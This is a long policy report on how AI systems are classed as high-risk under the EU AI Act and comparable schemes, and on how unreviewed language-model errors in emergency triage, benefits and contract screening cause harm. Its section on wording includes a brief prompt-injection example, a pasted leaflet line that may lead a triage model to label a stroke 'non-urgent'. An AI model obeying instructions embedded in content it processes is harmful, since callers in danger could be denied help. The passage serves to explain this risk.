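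A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption under any of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. A tool that looks for recruitment decisions departing from a company's past practice could qualify under condition (c), but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs tool that rates a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

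### General-purpose systems

Unlike a credit-scoring program, a general-purpose assistant has thousands of possible uses, and its provider may never have thought about most of them. The European Commission therefore judges the system's intended purpose by how the provider presents it, under paragraph 12 of the draft. If the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

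To stay out of the high-risk class, a company that sells an assistant for letters and summaries would have to rule out high-risk uses consistently in every manual, contract and sales page. One enthusiastic case study from a benefits office could undermine those exclusions. Paragraph 12 is also hard to reconcile with the Act's distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, because it uses foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended. Read literally, it could make nearly every general-purpose assistant high-risk, although the Commission describes the class as limited and proportionate.

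The argument for the rule is that a weaker one would be easy to circumvent. If one line of small print were enough to exclude high-risk uses, a provider could market its assistant to benefits offices and leave them with all the duties. The provider also writes the documents, so it can make them consistent. This argument is convincing for providers who court such customers, but less so for a small firm that innocently advertises "an assistant for any task". The final guidelines would help such firms if they showed what an adequate exclusion looks like.

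A clear exclusion also affects customers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider must then normally supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. An emergency service that ignored such an exclusion would take on the provider's duties and could not use this rule to get the documents it needs.

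### Human involvement and split systems

Putting a person in the process does not change a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons in paragraphs 70 and 71 that a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. A person's role can at most help to show that a system meets one of the four conditions, for instance because the system does only preparatory work. A model that recommends refusing a benefit does not meet any of these conditions merely because a clerk signs every refusal.

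Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose the emergency service uses the language model to extract symptoms from each message and an ordinary program to turn the symptoms into a label. Extraction on its own looks like converting unstructured data into structured data, which the Act's recitals give as an example of a narrow procedural task. But under paragraph 75, the parts count as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision.

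Paragraph 75 extends this to agentic systems, in which AI components coordinate and carry out linked actions. If one agent reads a claim, another looks up the claimant's history and a third drafts the refusal, the provider has to classify all three together. The provider can leave a component out of this classification only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

### Classifying the emergency service

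The emergency service falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients. The service's callers write instead of phoning, and the Act does not define "emergency calls", but the Commission suggests drawing on the EU's telecommunications code, in which emergency communication includes text messages. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system closely resembles this service. It is software that uses language processing to assign urgency to calls to 112, the European emergency number, and to route responders.

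None of the exemptions seems to fit. The label determines who gets an ambulance, so assigning it is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task. There is no earlier human decision to improve or compare. The model probably also profiles people, since it infers something about a person's health from a message that may well identify them. If the software qualified as a medical device, it could also be classed as high-risk by the product route.

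The service would still be high-risk if a dispatcher made every decision. The Commission gives the example of a system that listens to waiting calls and alerts a call-taker to the life-threatening ones. The call-taker decides what to do, but the system is high-risk because it has already classified the calls.

Point 5(d) does not cover a tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out relevant keywords, because the tool does not evaluate the call. It does cover an assistant that transcribes calls and detects words suggesting a medical emergency, because this helps to classify the calls by severity. A provider could turn the first tool into the second with a change as small as highlighting the words "chest pain".

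The treatment of disaster tools is also a little uneven. A wildfire system that gives clear recommendations on where to send staff is high-risk, even though it only supports human decisions. A system that interprets weather data to help officials position firefighters in advance is exempt as preparatory, partly because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. Human confirmation seems to matter more here than paragraph 70 suggests. The better distinction is that the wildfire system recommends a deployment, while the weather system supplies information for choosing one.

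### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

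Systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. The European Commission says that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private ambulance company with an older system has no such deadline, but it would have to decide whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant design change. There is a good case that it is, because an update can alter how the system treats borderline messages.

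### The medical-device regulators' table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework for grading medical software in 2014. It added more detailed guidance on describing software risks in 2025. The framework is not itself law, but regulators can build their own rules on it. It combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with how much the output contributes to care, and category IV is the highest:

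| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "informs" care if it adds to what a clinician knows without prompting immediate action. It "drives" care if it guides the next step, and the framework includes triage in this category. It "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action.

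A possible stroke is a critical situation, so the emergency service would be in category III because it performs triage. It could arguably be in category IV, because the software acts on the label immediately. If the model only gave a dispatcher background information, such as a summary of earlier messages from the same address, it would be in category II.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government last revised it in 2025. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which asks about matters such as the decision, the data and the people affected. The score gives one of four levels:

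| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

Good safeguards can lower the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. A project with an impact score of 80% would then drop from level IV to level III.

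The duties increase with the level. Systems at levels I and II can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Outside experts have to review systems from level II upwards. Explanations also become more specific, from general information at the lowest level to reasons for the individual decision at the highest.

Ambulance services in Canada are not normally a federal matter, so the directive serves only as a comparison here. Failing to send an ambulance can cause death, which is irreversible, and this suggests level IV. The emergency service could not operate in its present form at level III or IV, because the software acts without anyone reading the message first. The EU's high-risk class does not rule out automatic dispatch in the same way, but the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it.

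### The US federal test

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

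The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system but must document why. If the emergency service were federally run, its agency would have little chance of rebutting the presumption, because the model's label is the only basis for sending an ambulance.

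The words "principal basis" leave some room for human judgement. If dispatchers read every message, questioned the caller and used the label as one of several clues, the agency could argue that the label was not a principal basis. That argument would be hard to defend if the dispatchers followed the label 99% of the time.

### Does a human in the process lower the grade?

The four schemes would grade the emergency service roughly as follows:

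| Scheme | Software dispatches on the label | Dispatcher decides after seeing the label | Who grades the system first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Provider |
| IMDRF | III or IV | Usually III, or II if the label only informs | Manufacturer |
| Canada | Probably IV, so automatic dispatch is not allowed | Probably still III or IV | Department |
| US federal | High-impact | High-impact if the label is a principal basis | Agency |

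Of these schemes, the IMDRF's lowers the risk rating most when the decision is left to a professional. A doctor who has examined the patient can notice that the software is wrong, so the same error is less likely to cause harm. Canada's questionnaire gives full automation more points than partial automation, but the amount of human involvement is mainly a result of the grade. The EU and US schemes do not treat a use as lower-risk just because a person oversees it, although both consider how much the output influences the decision.

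The IMDRF approach makes sense where the professional has independent evidence and uses it. But a manufacturer can write "for information only" in the manual without knowing how staff will use the output on a busy night shift. A dispatcher who sees only the label has nothing to check it against, and research on human oversight gives reason to doubt that even well-informed reviewers catch most errors. The EU's rule is safer for a system that labels emergencies because the grade doesn't depend on the manufacturer's claim about how staff will use it.

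### The risks of letting providers classify their own systems

The AI Act requires the provider to make the initial classification before the system goes on the market, when there may be little evidence of how people will use it. The provider also has a strong financial interest in the result, because none of the provider or deployer duties for high-risk systems apply if the system qualifies for an exemption. By contrast, a Canadian department whose system moves from level III to level II still has some duties.

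To prevent abuse, the Act requires a provider that claims an exemption to document its reasons, including why the system does not profile people, and to register the system in an EU database. Regulation 2026/1744 simplified the registration but kept it. National authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and order corrections. According to the European Commission, they can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

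These checks depend on an authority noticing the system. Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can see the answers behind a grade and dispute them. In the EU, outsiders can start with the database, which the Commission encourages deployers to consult before they buy. But a provider has to register an exemption only if it accepts that its system is on the Annex III list. If a provider decides that its call-transcription tool does not evaluate calls, and so falls outside point 5(d) altogether, an emergency service that searches the database will find no entry for it.

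## How a wrong output becomes a harmful action when nobody reviews it

A system can be in the right risk class, with complete paperwork, and still pass a wrong label straight to the dispatch software. Whether the mistake hurts somebody depends on what the software does next and whether a person or an automated check can detect the error before it takes effect.

### One missed message, from label to harm

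Suppose the message about the father's strange speech and dropped cup is one of the two life-threatening messages the model gets wrong that day. Strange speech and a weak hand are typical signs of a stroke. The model outputs "non-urgent", the parser finds a valid label, and the software follows its rule and sends nobody. It marks the case as complete two seconds after the message arrives.

Doctors can generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. If the family waits for an ambulance that is not coming, or takes the lack of a response to mean the problem can wait until morning, the father may miss that treatment.

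Software alarms respond to technical faults, and here there are none:

| What the software monitors | Result for the father's message |
|---|---|
| Did the model answer in time? | Yes |
| Is the answer one of the two labels? | Yes |
| Did the dispatch rule run? | Yes, and it sent nobody, as designed |
| Is the day's number of "non-urgent" labels normal? | Yes, 902 instead of the correct 900 |

The software has no way to detect the father's stroke except through the model, so it can raise an alarm only if the model identifies the stroke.

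Needless dispatches are also easier to discover than missed emergencies. An ambulance crew sent to someone who is well reports the mistake, but when no ambulance goes, there is no crew to report it, and a hospital that admits the father the next day has no reason to connect him with an earlier message. An operator who adjusts the system in response to reported mistakes will therefore hear mostly about needless dispatches, and may make the system miss more emergencies.

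### How often language models miss emergencies

Researchers have recently tested language models on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The best-known test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The team wrote 60 case descriptions (vignettes) and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 versions of each, which produced 960 responses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions.

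At Noora Health, a non-profit working with hospitals in India, nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. A language model flags possible emergencies for them. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested the system's first version and its successor on 427 of these messages, including 147 emergencies, in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*.

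| System | Emergencies or high-risk cases tested | Share rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 64 responses to 4 vignettes | 51.6% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 415 responses to 28 vignettes | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory cases | 50 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory cases | 50 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory cases | 50 | 22% |
| Noora Health, first version | 147 real messages | 43.5% |
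| Noora Health, current version | 147 real messages | 19.0% |

All of these rates are above the 2% assumed for the emergency service. At 5.5% the service would miss five or six people a day, and at 19% it would miss 19. But the rates are not directly comparable, because each team defined an emergency differently.

The ChatGPT Health figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the service missed none in 128 responses. It would therefore be wrong to say that the service misses half of all emergencies.

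Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same four vignettes, without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, the models rated 17% of the emergencies too low. They rated 50% too low when they received the case in a patient's own words and could answer freely, and 21% when they had to answer the same message with a single letter. The scorers read all the free-text misses as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers included advice to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A physician who checked a sample of the answers considered most of them safe.

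Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured failure comes from the format of the test. But when an operator's software needs a label, the format is part of the system. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could write freely, and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 went from 25 to 4, while two Claude models were right in every run in both formats. The emergency service forces its model to answer in one word, so the model could label a message "non-urgent" when it would have replied "call an ambulance" if allowed to write freely.

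The largest test used the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared the urgency levels assigned by seven models with those assigned by physicians. The highest agreement was 0.467, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study doesn't give a rate of missed emergencies, but it does report that when predicting hospital admission, GPT-5 in its instant mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians had decided to admit.

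### Valid outputs with false content

A format check can only catch outputs that have the wrong form. In the Thessaloniki test, between 2.1% and 9.6% of outputs, depending on the model, were invalid in ways that software can easily detect, such as naming a clinic that did not exist. But among the valid outputs of the best-performing models, about 38% gave a different urgency level from the physician's.

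Even detectable failures are dangerous if the software handles them badly. If the emergency service's model produced invalid outputs at the same rates and the software treated them all as "non-urgent", the service would miss between two and ten more emergencies a day. A one-word label should fail less often than the Thessaloniki format, which required three items in a fixed order with the clinic's name in Greek capitals. In nine of the 1,680 psychiatric trials, the chatbot gave a valid label but the parser failed to find it.

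A model can invent a symptom or miss one. One Noora Health user, in the fifth month of pregnancy, asked what to do if there was swelling on the baby's lungs. The model extracted "breathing difficulty" as if the mother had reported it, and the system raised a false alarm. Another woman wrote that her due date had passed, but the list of 184 symptoms had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so the model extracted no symptom and the system missed the emergency. An invented symptom appears in the record, where a nurse can compare it with the message, but an empty list looks the same as the one for a healthy person.

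### Stated confidence and hidden thresholds

Having a person check only the cases where a model reports low confidence can miss serious errors. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, and 95.6% of them were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Such a check would have caught none of those emergencies.

A numerical probability is more useful, but the operator still has to decide how high it must be before an ambulance goes. Let p be the probability of an emergency, and let r be how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send an ambulance needlessly. Sending one is the better choice if the expected harm of staying put is greater than that of going:

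p · r > (1 − p) · 1

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless trip (r = 10), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The rule that dispatches an ambulance at 20% corresponds to r = 4. With two labels, greedy decoding sets the threshold at 50%, so r = 1. If the token probabilities reflected the chance of an emergency, an operator using greedy decoding would be treating a death as no worse than a needless trip, probably without realising it.

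Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this reasoning to re-examine the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked several models for a probability in one query and a recommendation in another, then worked out which value of r best explained the recommendations. The models ranked cases well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Their unprompted recommendations differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases, while the other models shown caught 94% to 100% and raised false alarms in 12% to 28%.

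When the prompt said that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. The same instruction shifted Claude models in the right direction but less than requested, and it barely affected some small models without step-by-step reasoning. The threshold explains only part of ChatGPT Health's result, and Yamin and colleagues could not test the product itself. If an operator doesn't specify r, the model applies its own value, which may change with the next model.

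### Wording, language and missing text

Irrelevant details can change a decision, especially in borderline cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from relatives or friends playing down the symptoms. In vignettes where two urgency levels were both acceptable, the recommendation differed from the usual one in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. In the emergency service, however, a remark such as "Mum thinks he's just tired" could move the father's message from one label to the other.

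*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of emergency calls that differed in only one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as Black. Repeated tests in English and Mandarin produced 19,800 outputs. The detail affected the call's priority when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, but made little difference when the facts made it clear. Gender had a larger effect in Mandarin and race a larger one in English, so a test in one language can miss a problem in another. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how often this would happen in real calls.

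Alt and colleagues warn that spelling mistakes, foreign words and unfamiliar languages can also lead to wrong outputs. Many of Noora Health's users type Indian languages in Roman letters. Jagga and colleagues cite earlier research in which this spelling lowered models' scores by up to 24 points out of 100 on a measure that combines missed emergencies and false alarms, even when the model correctly identified what the person meant.

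Software that cuts messages off at a fixed length may remove important words before the model receives them. A caller who describes a bad night in detail before mentioning chest pain may then get a label based only on the bad night. The label is valid and may even be right for the text the model received.

Extra text in a message can also cause errors, because the model may read it as an instruction. Suppose a caller pastes in a line from a health leaflet, "Treat as non-urgent if symptoms pass within minutes." The model may follow it and treat the case as non-urgent, although symptoms that pass within minutes can be a warning sign of a stroke.

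### Errors that multiply, repeat or arrive with an update

Many systems process a case in several steps. Suppose a system translates a message, extracts the symptoms, finds the patient's record, chooses a guideline and assigns a label. If each step is right 99% of the time when the earlier ones were right, the chance that all five are right is:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

If each of five steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about one case in 20 contains an error. With 20 such steps, only about 82% of cases are free of errors. For all five steps to be right in 99% of cases, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. The real result may be better than these figures suggest, because a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one and not every error changes the final label. However, a later step can only correct an error if it has access to the original message or some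 other evidence.

Other errors repeat from case to case. A caller whom one human dispatcher misunderstands may do better with another, whose blind spots are different, but a single model has the same blind spots for every caller. ChatGPT Health rated the asthma vignette without test results too low in 15 of 16 versions, and most of the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried made the same mistake. Calling again would probably not have helped that patient, and switching to another provider might not have either. In the psychiatric test, chatbots also nearly always gave the same answer when sent the same message again.

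An update can introduce such a fault overnight. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions from four model families:

| Family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in share of emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The newer Gemini model was far more accurate overall, but the share of emergencies it caught was 3.6 percentage points lower. That is a difference of one vignette out of only 28, so it could easily be chance. A real drop of that size would still be serious, because it would raise the number of misses in the emergency service from 2 to 5.6 a day.

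The operator would hardly notice, because the number of "urgent" labels would fall from 98 a day to about 94, and a count of that size normally varies by about ten from day to day. It would take about a month of counting to distinguish the drop from ordinary variation, and by then the service would have missed about 110 more people. If the provider didn't announce the update, the operator would have no particular reason to start counting.

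### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Automated decisions harmed people on a large scale well before language models. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared benefit claimants' reports with employers' quarterly wage records. According to the claimants' lawsuits, the system spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings.

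When the system found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. Fraud requires intent, but nobody examined whether the person had meant to deceive.

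Many people learned they had been accused only when they found money missing. Claimants and their lawyers sued in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that August. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 93%. It also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part, so involving staff had reduced errors but still left a great many. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

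### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake with averages. From 2016, the scheme later known as Robodebt compared the fortnightly income people had reported with their annual income in tax office records, divided by 26. Suppose somebody earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate 1,000 dollars of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

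The agency asked people to confirm or correct the figures online. If they did not respond, the system used the average to calculate a debt, which the agency could pass to a debt collector. Previously, staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for pay records. Automation removed that check and left recipients to disprove the debt, which could require payslips from years before. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

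Recipients complained publicly within months, but the scheme continued until 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began.

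Neither system contained a language model, and both calculated what their designers had specified. The wrong assumption was in a rule that anyone could have read, but in a language model the same kind of assumption could be encoded in the weights, where an auditor cannot read it.

### The screening of Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to help choose which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel (Roberts, Coleman and Umansky, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, ProPublica, 2025). The model's task was to label as "munchable" any contract the department could do without. The program sent the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, although contracts can be much longer. The program marked more than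 2,000 contracts as munchable.

The model also output a value of $34 million for each of more than a thousand contracts, some of which were actually worth as little as $35,000. The values were valid numbers, so they would have passed a format check. A check for repeated values would have exposed the problem, since a thousand unrelated contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

Contracts on the list were not cancelled automatically. The engineer told ProPublica that mistakes had been made and that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica traced at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The model may not have caused those cancellations, because staff might have chosen the same contracts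 without it. But staff had to defend only the contracts on the list, which shows that an unreliable output can influence what people review.

### Noora Health's emergency flags

Noora Health's service is a better-documented case from 2026, because its developers measured the errors of a language model that was handling live messages. The first version gave the model a list of danger signs and asked whether a message was an emergency. Nurses saw the flag and could override it. The developers had tuned the system to catch emergencies even if that meant more false alarms, and these became a burden in daily use. Yet in a later test, this version missed 64 of 147 emergencies, partly because the clinicians used an unwritten decision tree that nobody had given to the model.

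When the developers replaced the list in the prompt with 231 written rules, the model caught 83.7% of emergencies, up from 56.5%. In the current version, which went live in June 2026, the model only extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and an ordinary program applies the rules. This version caught 81.0% in the test, which is not measurably different. But it lets clinicians see which step went wrong and correct a rule themselves. They have added 48 rules so far.

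Since June the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as wrong, and Jagga and colleagues report no increase in missed emergencies. Both findings depend on busy nurses noticing and recording mistakes. In the test, where two clinicians labelled every message, about 38% of the flags were wrong. The new rules may explain some of the difference, but nurses may also let wrong flags stand because of time pressure or automation bias.

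If 82.2% of the flags were right and the system caught 81% of all emergencies, as in the test, then by a rough calculation it has failed to flag about 5,500 emergencies since June. Nurses still answer the messages, so they have a chance to notice the ones it missed. Nobody would have had that chance if software had replied automatically to every message without a flag. Jagga and colleagues have no data yet on what happened to the patients, but a planned randomised trial is meant to provide it.

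### When unreviewed automation can do better than people

The argument for automation is that people also make mistakes and are often slow. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites evidence that even trained nurses may misjudge a substantial minority of cases. The experts who set the reference answers also disagree. Noora Health's two clinicians gave the same label to 83% of messages, and pairs of clinicians in the psychiatric study agreed only 63% of the time on its four-level scale. A fair test therefore compares the software with the people it would replace, including how long patients wait for them.

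The emergency service can illustrate this. Suppose dispatchers who read every message would miss 1% of emergencies, compared with the model's 2%, but a queue builds up and the wait seriously harms a share w of the people whom they do identify. If every missed person also comes to serious harm, the model is better when:

0.01 + 0.99w > 0.02

This is true if w is above about 1%. If the wait harms 5%, the dispatchers' system harms about six people a day and the model's system harms two. The result could easily reverse if the dispatchers were prompt, or if the model missed 19% of emergencies, as in the Noora Health test. An operator needs to measure all three quantities, and w is probably the hardest to measure.

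Some evidence favours the models. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), older classifiers rated 27% to 31% of emergencies at least two levels too low, while the four best language-model setups made no such error. But the test had only 26 emergencies, so by the rule of three the true rate could be about 11%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases too low, and no study reported serious harm caused by the AI. That is mildly reassuring, but studies can easily miss harm to people a tool sent home.

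Language models also seem to do better when experts have written down how to decide. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) had a model select the telephone guideline that a nurse would use and answer its questions. On part of the test set, the share of cases rated too urgent fell from as much as 50% with direct prompting to at most 2%, while the share rated not urgent enough stayed small. The researchers work for the company that built the system, so an independent test would be valuable.

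Good average performance is still not enough if the errors happen at the same time. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that expected performance is a weak guide where rare failures cause most of the harm. A model could outperform dispatchers all year and then fail during a heatwave, when many callers describe the same unfamiliar symptoms and every ambulance is needed. The operator therefore has to compare the model with people under such conditions as well, and repeat the comparison after each update.

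Speed matters much less in other cases. Michigan and Australia could have waited a few weeks for a clerk to check a payslip before demanding money, with little harm to them from the delay. Their automatic decisions were consistent, but they all relied on the same wrong assumption.

In the emergency service, the case for automation is much stronger for "urgent" than for "non-urgent". If the service acts on "urgent" without review, an ambulance reaches a stroke patient sooner, and the crew finds out on arrival if the label was wrong. Acting on "non-urgent" without review saves staff time but doesn't help the patient, and the service may never discover a mistake.

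## Human review and automatic checks between output and action

The emergency service could act at once on messages labelled "urgent" and hold every message labelled "non-urgent" for a check. It would then have to check 902 messages a day to find the two from people in mortal danger. A dispatcher could read them, or the service could use a probability threshold, a second model or a conventional program. These methods miss different errors, so a service will probably need more than one.

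### What makes review a real check

Besides time and authority, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model. In the emergency service, this means the caller's own words and ideally a way to call back. The reviewer also needs enough medical knowledge to suspect a stroke. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) lists similar conditions in its summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. One is that staff can overrule the system without fear of repercussions. A form that makes staff justify every label they change, but none that they keep, can discourage them from overruling the system.

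The service also needs to record when reviewers overrule the model and whether they were right. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors will correct about 42 "non-urgent" labels a month. If a month passes with no corrections, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the messages.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, uses the term "ceremonial review" for a formal sign-off without real examination. It warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent.

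People can also supervise without approving each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "in the loop" as approving each decision, one "on the loop" as monitoring the system and stepping in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" as setting objectives and reviewing overall results. Only the person in the loop could get the father his ambulance in time; a manager over the loop might not learn about him until reviewing the quarterly figures.

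### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the text as amended in 2026, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible for it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
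- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

The Act specifies how many people must check an output for only one use, remote biometric identification. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could install a stop button and warn about automation bias in the manual, but dispatchers might still miss most errors. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much time they need per case.

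In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk. An organisation could test its oversight by adding known errors to the outputs under review and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Why people miss rare errors

Aviation researchers studied automation bias long before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A dispatcher makes the first kind of error by sending an ambulance because of a false "urgent" label, and the second by skimming past the father's message because nothing marked it as serious.

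In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such errors are hard to avoid. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing earlier research on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators also get less practice, so their skills have faded by the time they must take over, usually in a difficult situation.

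A dispatcher at the emergency service who spends 30 seconds on each "non-urgent" message will meet an error about once every 3 hours and 45 minutes, because errors occur in only about one message in 451. Reviewers may miss many errors this rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading messages is a different task, but the dispatcher's errors are even rarer than those targets, so a catch rate of 70% may be optimistic.

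A heavy workload makes the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks under cognitive load. Staff beliefs about a system may matter too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests that caseworkers may rely too much on Avola, a tool that supports their decisions on benefits, because they think it simply applies the law. This is a plausible scenario rather than a measured effect.

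### Professionals who received wrong advice

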